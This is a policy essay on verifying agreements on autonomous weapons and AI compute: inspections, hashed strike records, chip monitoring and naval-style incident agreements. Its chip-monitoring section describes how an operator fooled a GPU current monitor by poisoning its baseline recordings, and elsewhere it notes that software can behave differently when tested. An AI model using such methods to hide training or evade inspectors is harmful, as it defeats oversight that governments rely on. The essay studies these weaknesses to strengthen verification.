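Governments that accept a limit on autonomous weapons will want to know whether their rivals are keeping it. Looking at the weapons will not tell them much, because a drone whose pilot approves every strike can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own targets. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann pointed out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that turning one into the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive.

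An inspector who finds a remotely piloted drone cannot tell whether it will still be remotely piloted the next day, so verification has to rely mostly on other evidence, such as the number of drones, how their owner tests them, the records they leave and what the people who work on them know.

### Why states refuse inspectors

A state that fears cheating can ask the other side to allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to this because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating often also sees things that would be useful in a war.

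In their model, one state might arm secretly while the other watches. A deal works only if monitoring is good enough to deter the first state from cheating but does not reveal so much that the second would do better to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose that inspectors need to catch 40 per cent of violations to deter cheating, but that the access needed to catch even 30 per cent would show the second state where to aim its missiles. No level of access meets both requirements, so the two states keep arming even though a deal would save them both money. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the states in the model would always reach a deal.

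Iraq is the clearest of their cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm the suspension, the inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had concealed the programmes. But that office also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The recordings make this account persuasive, though nobody can know whether Saddam would have opened the palaces to inspectors from a less hostile country.

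The severity of the trade-off also depends on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and industry use it. A plant that enriches uranium can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little there about the country's other forces. Ships are used everywhere, but outsiders can tell a battleship from a freighter without going aboard.

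Agreement is hardest when a technology is widespread and its peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart. Both were true of satellites by the late 1970s, and three rounds of American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors examining its spacecraft closely enough to tell which they were built to do.

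To check that a targeting program waits for a person's approval, inspectors might have to read its code and see which sensors feed it. They could then learn how it recognises a missile launcher, which would help their own country build better decoys. Turkey has already objected to sharing source code.

States can partly avoid this by limiting how armed forces use AI, because others may be able to check that use without examining the software. However, nobody can respond until a violation has occurred.

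### What nuclear inspectors could measure

American and Soviet negotiators found a way to reduce the trade-off in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, but later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and production methods. US negotiators then proposed monitoring only one missile factory, using a sensor that would detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments decided that the monitoring was good enough.

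The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz call the two "externally identical", but the treaty refers only to missile stages that are "outwardly similar". The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they emitted neutrons in different patterns. Inspectors at missile bases could measure these patterns with a detector while the missile stayed in its canister.

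A neutron count does not depend on trusting the missile's owner, and both sides can repeat it. AI still has no equivalent.

A treaty can collapse even when inspectors have good ways to measure compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The inspectors' methods still worked, but using them required Russia's consent. Negotiators of AI agreements should therefore include some verification methods that still work after a government stops cooperating.

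### Counting and testing weapons

The main methods differ in what they can detect and in how much they reveal:

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting visible hardware** | The number and location of ships, launchers and large drones | Little beyond what satellites already show | In use for decades |
| **Witnessed tests** | That a weapon can attack without an operator | Its range, sensors and performance | Familiar for other weapons, but states have no agreed test for autonomy |
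| **Registered software** | That a program has changed since its review | Very little, if the rival sees only a code | Proposed, using common techniques |
| **Sealed strike records** | Whether a person ordered a particular strike | Nothing until a dispute, then details of that strike | An outline design |
| **Monitoring chips and data centres** | Large-scale training of AI models | Where the chips are, and possibly what they are doing | Inspectors could start now, but most sensors are experimental |
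| **Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence** | Any violation that enough people know about | Potentially anything the source knows | Available now, with uncertain results |

Counting weapons works best when they are large and slow to build. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors because governments trusted their spies and the newspapers to notice a battleship under construction. The same governments failed to limit aircraft because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers, and because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were.

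Coe and Vaynman think American and Soviet negotiators could limit missiles in 1972, after failing in 1964, because satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Missiles had also become easier to tell from civilian space rockets, so satellites may not be the whole explanation.

Gubrud and Altmann expected a ban on all armed drones to be simple to verify, because a vehicle with no room for a crew is easy to recognise. That is still true of large aircraft and ships, but no longer of small drones, which Ukraine builds by the million and which can look the same as civilian models.

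The SALT II agreement of 1979 suggests a way to count weapons whose software nobody can check. Once either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. A drone agreement could likewise count every drone of a type as autonomous once one of them had attacked without an operator. Armed forces would dislike this rule because it would count as autonomous many drones they fly by remote control, but it would remove most of the benefit of secretly switching drones to autonomous mode through software.

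Checking compliance with a rule on autonomous weapons depends on observing tests. Invited observers could cut a drone's radio link and see whether it still chooses and attacks a target. An attack would prove that the drone can operate autonomously, but the lack of one would prove very little, because software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests.

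An army cannot easily hide a whole test programme, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials that satellites may detect and many people may know about. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store remotely operated weapons. These checks are probably less effective when a country is at war, because it can test new software in combat, where nobody can tell a trial from an ordinary attack.

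### Sealing software and strike records

A **hash** is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a computer file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A state can therefore give a rival the hash of a file without revealing the file, and later prove that the file has not changed.

Inspectors could use hashes, short codes computed from a system's software, to detect updates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system with the current state of its AI model and tying the weapon's legal review to that state. If the software has changed by the next check, the owner loses permission to use the system or can use it for fewer purposes. The proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. A mismatched hash would show that the software had changed, but an inspector could not tell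 from it whether the change was a harmless repair or a new ability to choose targets. Even if the hash matched, the software could be changed the following day.

Gubrud and Altmann would use hashes to check strikes after they happen:

1. The weapon works only when its operator and commander have identified themselves, for example with physical keys.
2. When the operator orders a strike, the control console saves the order, what was on the screen and a video of the operator's hands.
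3. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, calculates a hash of this record and adds the time.
4. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires.
5. International inspectors periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the records themselves.

If another country later alleges that the weapon acted alone, the state can hand over the record of that one strike. The inspectors recalculate the record's hash, compare it with the one they hold, and check that the order came before the shot. Until then, anyone who stole the inspectors' database would find only meaningless strings of characters.

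A glass box, which keeps a hashed record of what the operator did, comes closest to showing whether a person controlled a strike, and it would have helped investigators examine the one that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. But a hash only proves that nobody has altered a record since the console made it. It cannot show that the operator thought about the target, so a careless officer could still leave a perfect set of records. A state could also build weapons without glass boxes and never register them.

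Gubrud and Altmann's console contacts the weapon immediately after the order to fire, but jamming can cut that link before the strike. The system could instead record the moment when the pilot chooses a target, while the link still works. It would then need evidence that the drone did not switch targets afterwards, and that evidence may be lost when the drone explodes. Nobody appears to have tested the design in a war.

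### Monitoring chips and data centres

Inspectors can check limits on frontier models by looking for the chips that firms use to train them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared computing. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

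Finding secret data centres may be the harder task. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it draws 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. In the one study behind this figure, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The cooling for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

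Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million untraced. They could not rule out a data centre with as many as 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding it.

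Plan A, the proposed joint slowdown, assumes that inspectors would miss only 1.5 per cent of existing chips. That would be about 300,000 chips today, well below Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million. The gap is a reason to test Plan A's assumption before relying on it, although the figures are not directly comparable because both governments would help with the search under Plan A.

Inspectors can visit and count the chips that a state has declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less invasive way to check where a chip is, by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip between server and chip takes less than 10 milliseconds,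 the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away.

Neither method shows what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws can show this. The operator of a single Nvidia chip declares that it is only idle or running an existing model for users. A verifier records the current during this permitted work, and a program then flags any current that looks different. Over a day's recordings, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, but it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a practical system would need to combine readings before alerting anyone.

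A dishonest operator could also corrupt the initial recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the problem. Running some undisguised training as a check did not reveal it either, because the monitor still detected the undisguised training. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the monitor and adapts to it.

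Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all of this traffic. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors could later demand that a separate, secure facility check any part of it without showing it to them. Both sides could observe the hashes as they leave, so neither would have to trust a processor the other controls. The device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not directly stop the work. It exists only as a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

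Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such methods, but that cheaters will probably be able to evade the technical ones until research advances substantially. Even mature chip monitoring would do little to verify limits on weapons, because a drone's guidance program runs on a small onboard computer and an army can probably run targeting software on far fewer chips than these methods are meant to detect. Military data centres also hold secrets that a rival's inspectors could not expect to see.

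### People who know

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use. But they cannot say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews may also fail to detect a good liar.

These methods could suit autonomous weapons better than chip monitoring does. If an army trains its soldiers to use drones without approving each strike, thousands of people will know, though a hidden setting known only to a few programmers is much less likely to be exposed. Gubrud and Altmann would legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations. But a soldier who reports one to a foreign body may face prosecution for treason, so a treaty would also have to offer secrecy and possibly asylum.

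Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, which makes them valuable after inspectors have left. But they can also miss a great deal. Iraq, for example, hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Information from spies is also hard to use in public, because other governments cannot check it and the agency may need to protect its source.

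### How many inspections are enough

The number of inspections needed depends on what cheating would gain. In this illustrative example, undetected cheating gains a state 4 points and being caught costs it 6. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth

4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p*

on average. This falls below zero once *p* exceeds 4/(4 + 6), or 40 per cent.

If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* inspections catches it is 1 − 0.9^*n*. Four inspections give a 34 per cent chance, and five give 41 per cent.

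If a state can change its software between visits, each inspection might catch only 2 per cent of violations. The chance of catching a given violation in *n* inspections is then 1 − 0.98^*n*, so it takes 26 inspections to pass 40 per cent. Random timing would help, since a state that knows the inspection date can reload the permitted program the night before.

More inspections also mean more false alarms. If each visit has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a false accusation against a complying state, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 5 per cent over five visits and 23 per cent over 26.

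The assumption of independence also matters. Extra inspections add nothing if the violation is at a base that inspectors never visit, or if every team uses the same faulty test. Automated checks can be far more numerous, but they have the same limitation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 randomly chosen checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, but only if the device captures all the traffic.

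Inspectors can test themselves by agreeing with the host government to plant mock violations without telling the inspecting team where they are. If the team misses most of them, a clean report from that team is weak evidence that the state is complying. The mock violations should resemble what a determined cheat would do, since Kimpson's monitor caught obvious training but missed disguised training.

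### Judging the evidence

Research on verification often covers how to detect violations but not how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, acknowledge that they do not specify what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Without an agreed procedure, each government judges the evidence for itself.

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over compliance. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, and US officials did not publicly identify the missile until 2017. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's launcher and canister near Moscow. The United States declined to attend because people cannot tell how far a missile flies by seeing it on display. Russia continued to deny the violation, and the United States left the treaty that August. Displaying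 a drone would be equally poor evidence of how it chooses targets.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral organisation trusted by both sides could inspect everything and report only whether a state is complying, which would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. States may still fear that the organisation is biased or that a rival's spies have infiltrated it, as happened in Iraq.

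Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, investigators make findings and member states decide on penalties. Investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, and in April 2021 member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights under the convention. The penalty was mild, but Russia could not veto it. In 2017, Russia had used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an earlier investigation. A treaty on autonomous weapons with many members could copy this arrangement. An agreement between the United States and China could not settle disputes by majority vote, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand which records and measurements count as proof.

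### Responses that rivals will believe

A threatened response deters cheating only if governments would still want to carry it out after catching the cheat. Few governments would go to war over a software update that violated a treaty. A threat to leave the treaty is more believable, but leaving frees the cheat from every remaining limit. A better first response might be to suspend one matching obligation. If a state deploys more long-range drones than it is allowed, its rivals could exceed their own limits by the same number until it withdraws the extra drones. Suppliers could also stop selling it chips or components.

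Inspectors have a much harder task when a state doubts that others will punish violations. If others punish only half of the violations that inspectors prove, the state in the worked example must expect an 80 per cent chance of detection, instead of 40 per cent, to be deterred. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation, that takes 16 inspections instead of five. Governments can make their threats more credible by agreeing on the responses in advance and preparing the forces or laws they would need.

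Gan found that agreements on frontier AI weaken as computing power grows, so a procedure that is fast enough in the first year may be too slow in the third. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the monitoring equipment, such as shutting down chips. This guards against abuse, but the approval needs a deadline, or one reluctant government could delay enforcement until the violation was complete.

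### Handling false accusations

In 2002, US intelligence agencies based their conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons almost entirely on presumption. The lack of evidence did not surprise them because Iraq had been good at hiding things before, but this reasoning leaves an innocent state no way to clear itself.

Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, that a government which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. This presumption is useful because without it, a state that was cheating could just keep inspectors out. But the case of Iraq shows how it could condemn a state that is protecting a different secret. An agreement could treat refusal as a breach of procedure with its own limited penalty, and let the accused state offer other evidence before anyone treats the refusal as proof of banned weapons.

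Sealed strike records are particularly useful for refuting false allegations, an ability Gubrud and Altmann count among the main benefits for states that accept monitoring. The accuser would name the strike and present its evidence confidentially, and the accused would have a fixed time to produce the matching record. If the hashes match and a person gave the order in time, the inspectors would publish that finding as prominently as the accusation. If the record is missing, the accused should have to explain why, since a glass box can fail or burn. Several missing records from one unit would be much harder to excuse.

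## Reducing danger before a treaty exists

There is no agreement on autonomous weapons for inspectors to verify. The Associated Press reported that the Geneva talks in November ended with a plan to hold more talks. In the meantime, rival states can agree on how their forces will behave when they meet. Even governments that refuse limits on weapons may accept such an agreement, because it lets them keep all the weapons they have. The United States and the Soviet Union made one for their navies in 1972, during their nuclear arms race.

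### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and their crews and pilots made threatening moves at close range. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement because they kept to practical questions and avoided political attention. They left out encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on it.

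A summary by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, lists the main rules:

- Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and use recognised signals when they manoeuvre close together.
- Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance from the ships they are watching.
- Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
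- Pilots must not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and officers met every year to review what had happened. In 1973, a protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). In 1985, the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but they don't explain what happened after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's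 channel, and the American fleet commander recalled that the harassment stopped.

The agreement worked less well when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement applied to the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about what foreign warships could do closer to shore. They settled that dispute separately the following year.

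### Adapting it to autonomous systems

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement" as an idea for study. It would set rules of the road for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, and might include a hotline and notice of deployments in disputed areas. Its great advantage is that it largely avoids the verification problem, because a rival that cannot read a drone boat's code can still see whether the boat kept its distance.

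Horowitz and Scharre's ideal is a rule that no state gains by breaking. For example, a country might announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every country did the same, none would have a reason to start shooting. Rules fail when states gain by breaking them. Before the First World War, the law required warships to stop and search merchant ships before sinking them, but a submarine that surfaced to do so exposed itself to attack, and the rule collapsed.

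Older agreements do not fit uncrewed craft well. The 1972 text defines aircraft as "manned", and the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew. Britain and Russia began to fix this in May 2021. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of Amendments to the Agreement* (2021) deletes the word "manned" from a paragraph of their own incidents agreement, apparently the one defining aircraft. It also requires ships to make radio contact within about 3.7 kilometres of each other by day or 5.6 kilometres at night, and it forbids deliberate jamming of the other side's communications. The protocol had not entered into force when Britain published it that June, but it shows that rivals can negotiate such details when relations are poor.

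### Other measures and the dangers they address

**Hotlines** help when a government cannot tell whether another state's machine acted on orders or malfunctioned. The caller can say that nobody intended the act, but a government that did intend it would say the same. The message is more believable if the caller also does something the other side can see, such as recalling every craft of the same type. Some craft may be out of radio contact and continue their mission, so the caller should say which ones.

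**Notice of exercises and deployments** makes a rival less likely to mistake a routine movement for preparation to attack. The notice also has to reach people nearby. In 2020, American fishing boats in the Bering Sea ended up in the middle of a Russian naval exercise. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that the US Coast Guard had known about the exercise but had no way to tell the boats in time.

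Agreed minimum distances between vessels give people time to correct a machine's error. If two vessels approach each other at a combined 30 knots, a limit of three nautical miles gives their operators six minutes to prevent a collision, and a limit of two gives them four. States could also keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, but Horowitz and Scharre note that the riskiest areas are usually disputed, and a government may fear that staying out weakens its claim.

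**Markings**, such as lights or a radio signal, can show a captain that a craft has nobody aboard. This can affect how a state responds to an attack. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people over an unmanned aircraft would be disproportionate. But a false marking could be worse than none, and it is hard to mark how a craft is controlled when many switch between remote and autonomous control during one mission.

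**Exchanging testing and legal-review practices** addresses the fear that a rival is cutting corners. Governments can describe the checks a weapon must pass without revealing how it performs, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of weapons but keeps its own reviews private. However, a rival may learn to build more reliable military systems, and whether that is worse than facing unreliable ones depends on the system. A faulty early-warning system endangers both sides, so helping a rival test one is probably worthwhile, but few governments would want to improve a rival's attack drones.

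**Shared definitions** prevent two governments from signing the same sentence with different meanings. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese specialists, who have worked on a common glossary of AI terms. The participants do not speak for their governments, so they can explore an idea without committing anyone to it, but their definitions have no force until officials adopt them. The glossary could help American and Chinese officials define the human involvement that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen.

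### Human control over nuclear launch

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the REAIM summit text in Seoul, which included a broader call for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made that broader commitment in 2022. Under the Lima wording, software could still conclude that missiles are incoming, and a leader could have a few minutes to accept or reject that conclusion.

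By the end of 2024, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had made no equivalent public promise. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which could reportedly retaliate semi-automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

Some progress has followed, mostly within single countries. In December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Internationally, the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems is not binding, and the Shenzhen agreement leaves open whether people must also control early warning.

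These pledges are easy to make because, as Horowitz and Scharre point out, most states would sign only if they already meant to keep people in charge. For the same reason, a pledge is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do later. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may want automatic retaliation. It could even argue that automatic retaliation is safer, because leaders who know it is certain can wait for better information before they launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (the journal article) predicts that countries will take fewer risks with nuclear AI when they are confident that their forces would survive an attack. A pledge is therefore more likely to last if the parties also avoid threatening each other's submarines and mobile missiles.

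Horowitz and Scharre also suggest banning nuclear weapons from uncrewed bombers and submarines that are meant to return to base. They knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed one by 2021, so governments would have had little to give up. Missiles, which also carry no crew, would remain legal.

### An uncrewed vessel rams a rival's ship

Encounters with uncrewed vessels are becoming more likely. UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) counts 60 programmes to develop them in 17 countries and finds a notable rise in incidents since 2023. Suppose a country sends two armed, uncrewed patrol boats into disputed waters. At night, one misjudges a turn by a rival's frigate and rams it without any human order, injuring four sailors.

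| Stage | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Days before** | The frigate's captain knows nothing about the patrol. | The owner has announced the patrol and marked both boats as uncrewed. |
| **Six minutes before** | The captain calls the boat by radio and nobody answers. | An operator ashore must answer. If the operator has lost contact with the boat, it must stop. |
| **Collision** | The captain fears that the second boat carries explosives and fires on it. It fires back. | The second boat stops at once. The captain can see this and has less reason to fire. |
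| **First hour** | The owner does not know what happened and denies responsibility. The rival assumes an attack. | The owner calls to say that nobody ordered the collision, and recalls all boats of that type. |
| **First day** | Video of the injured sailors spreads, and both governments make accusations. | Both governments publish the facts they agree on. |
| **Following months** | Both navies send more ships. | The owner pays for the damage, hands over the boat's records and explains the fault at the annual review. |

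The best chance to prevent the crisis comes six minutes before the collision, when an operator can still turn the boat away. A hotline can only limit the damage afterwards, so states have good reason to negotiate distances and a rule for lost contact first, even though a hotline may be easier to announce at a summit. A ban on jamming would also help, because the frigate's own jammer could cut the operator's link to the boat.

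The first column also shows a gap in the rule that autonomous ships may only fire back. The captain fired in what seemed to be self-defence, and the second boat fired back, as its owner had announced it would, so both sides followed the rule and still ended up shooting. An agreement would need to cover what happens after a collision, and might require autonomous craft nearby to hold fire until a person takes control.

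If the owner did order the ramming, the same measures give it an excuse. Baker (2025) warns in *Caught in the Undertow* that gaps in maritime law let states use uncrewed vessels aggressively with few legal consequences, and that a state which misjudges its opponent's patience may set off an unexpected escalation. Making the owner pay for the damage whether or not it intended the collision would make this less attractive. The rival should also keep a record of collisions, because a third accident with the same type of boat in the same disputed waters would look deliberate, even if the first was believable and led to a recall.

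Public pressure can shorten the time available for all this. Anthony and colleagues recommend that governments publish a statement within 12 hours explaining what happened, before speculation spreads. That is difficult if investigators need days to read the boat's records, so the first statement should include only what both sides can already confirm.

### Whether such measures prevent crises

The evidence is encouraging for the 1972 agreement and mixed for its successors. China and the United States agreed on regular maritime consultations in 1998 and on rules for encounters in 2014, yet dangerous encounters have continued. In December 2022, the United States complained that a Chinese fighter had flown unsafely close to one of its surveillance aircraft. Navies from more than 20 countries adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014, but it is voluntary. It was also not written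 for coastguards, whose ships are involved in many of the confrontations in the South China Sea. Anthony and colleagues report that China has resisted extending the code to coastguards.

Measures can also make a clash less deadly without preventing it. Agreements between India and China did not stop their troops from fighting in the Himalayas in 2020, and at least 20 Indian soldiers died. But both sides generally kept to their agreements not to use firearms. A study that measured only whether fighting broke out would record the agreements as a complete failure.

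Nobody can say how many crises these measures have prevented, because a crisis that does not happen leaves little trace. States may also sign them mainly when relations are already improving. The 1983 protest is valuable evidence because relations were very bad at the time, though the account of it comes from American officers who had reason to be proud of the agreement.

Critics object that governments abandon such measures just when they need them. China suspended several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Six months later, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Anthony and colleagues add that hotlines between China and South East Asian states reportedly played no major role in the many South China Sea incidents after 2016.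 They also note that, as of March 2023, the last US-Russian review under the 1972 agreement had taken place in May 2021.

The objection applies most to measures that need somebody to answer a call. A boat that stops automatically when it loses contact will still stop during a quarrel, unless its owner changes the software. Whether governments accept safety measures also depends on their motives. In 1972, the American and Soviet navies both sailed all over the world and wanted to avoid collisions. A government that wants foreign warships to leave nearby waters may prefer encounters to stay dangerous and treat a safety rule as a concession, because safer encounters would make it easier for the warships to come back.

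Regular use is the best test of whether a measure would survive a crisis. Officers can place unannounced test calls and record how long the other side takes to answer and whether the person who answers can reach somebody with authority. Cancelled review meetings, late notices and autonomous patrols missing from the notices would all be warnings that the measure might fail. If a government regularly closes these channels to punish its rival, planners should assume that they will be closed in a crisis and rely instead on separation distances and automatic stops.

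These measures could also take the place of real limits. The 1972 agreement did not, since Washington and Moscow signed it at the same summit as their first limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences. The risk is greater for autonomous weapons, because the United States already prefers voluntary norms to a treaty and could point to a successful hotline as proof that norms are enough. Governments that want a treaty can guard against this by stating in each measure that it does not replace negotiations. If a government then cites the measure to block a negotiating mandate, the others will know that it is using safety talks to avoid limits.
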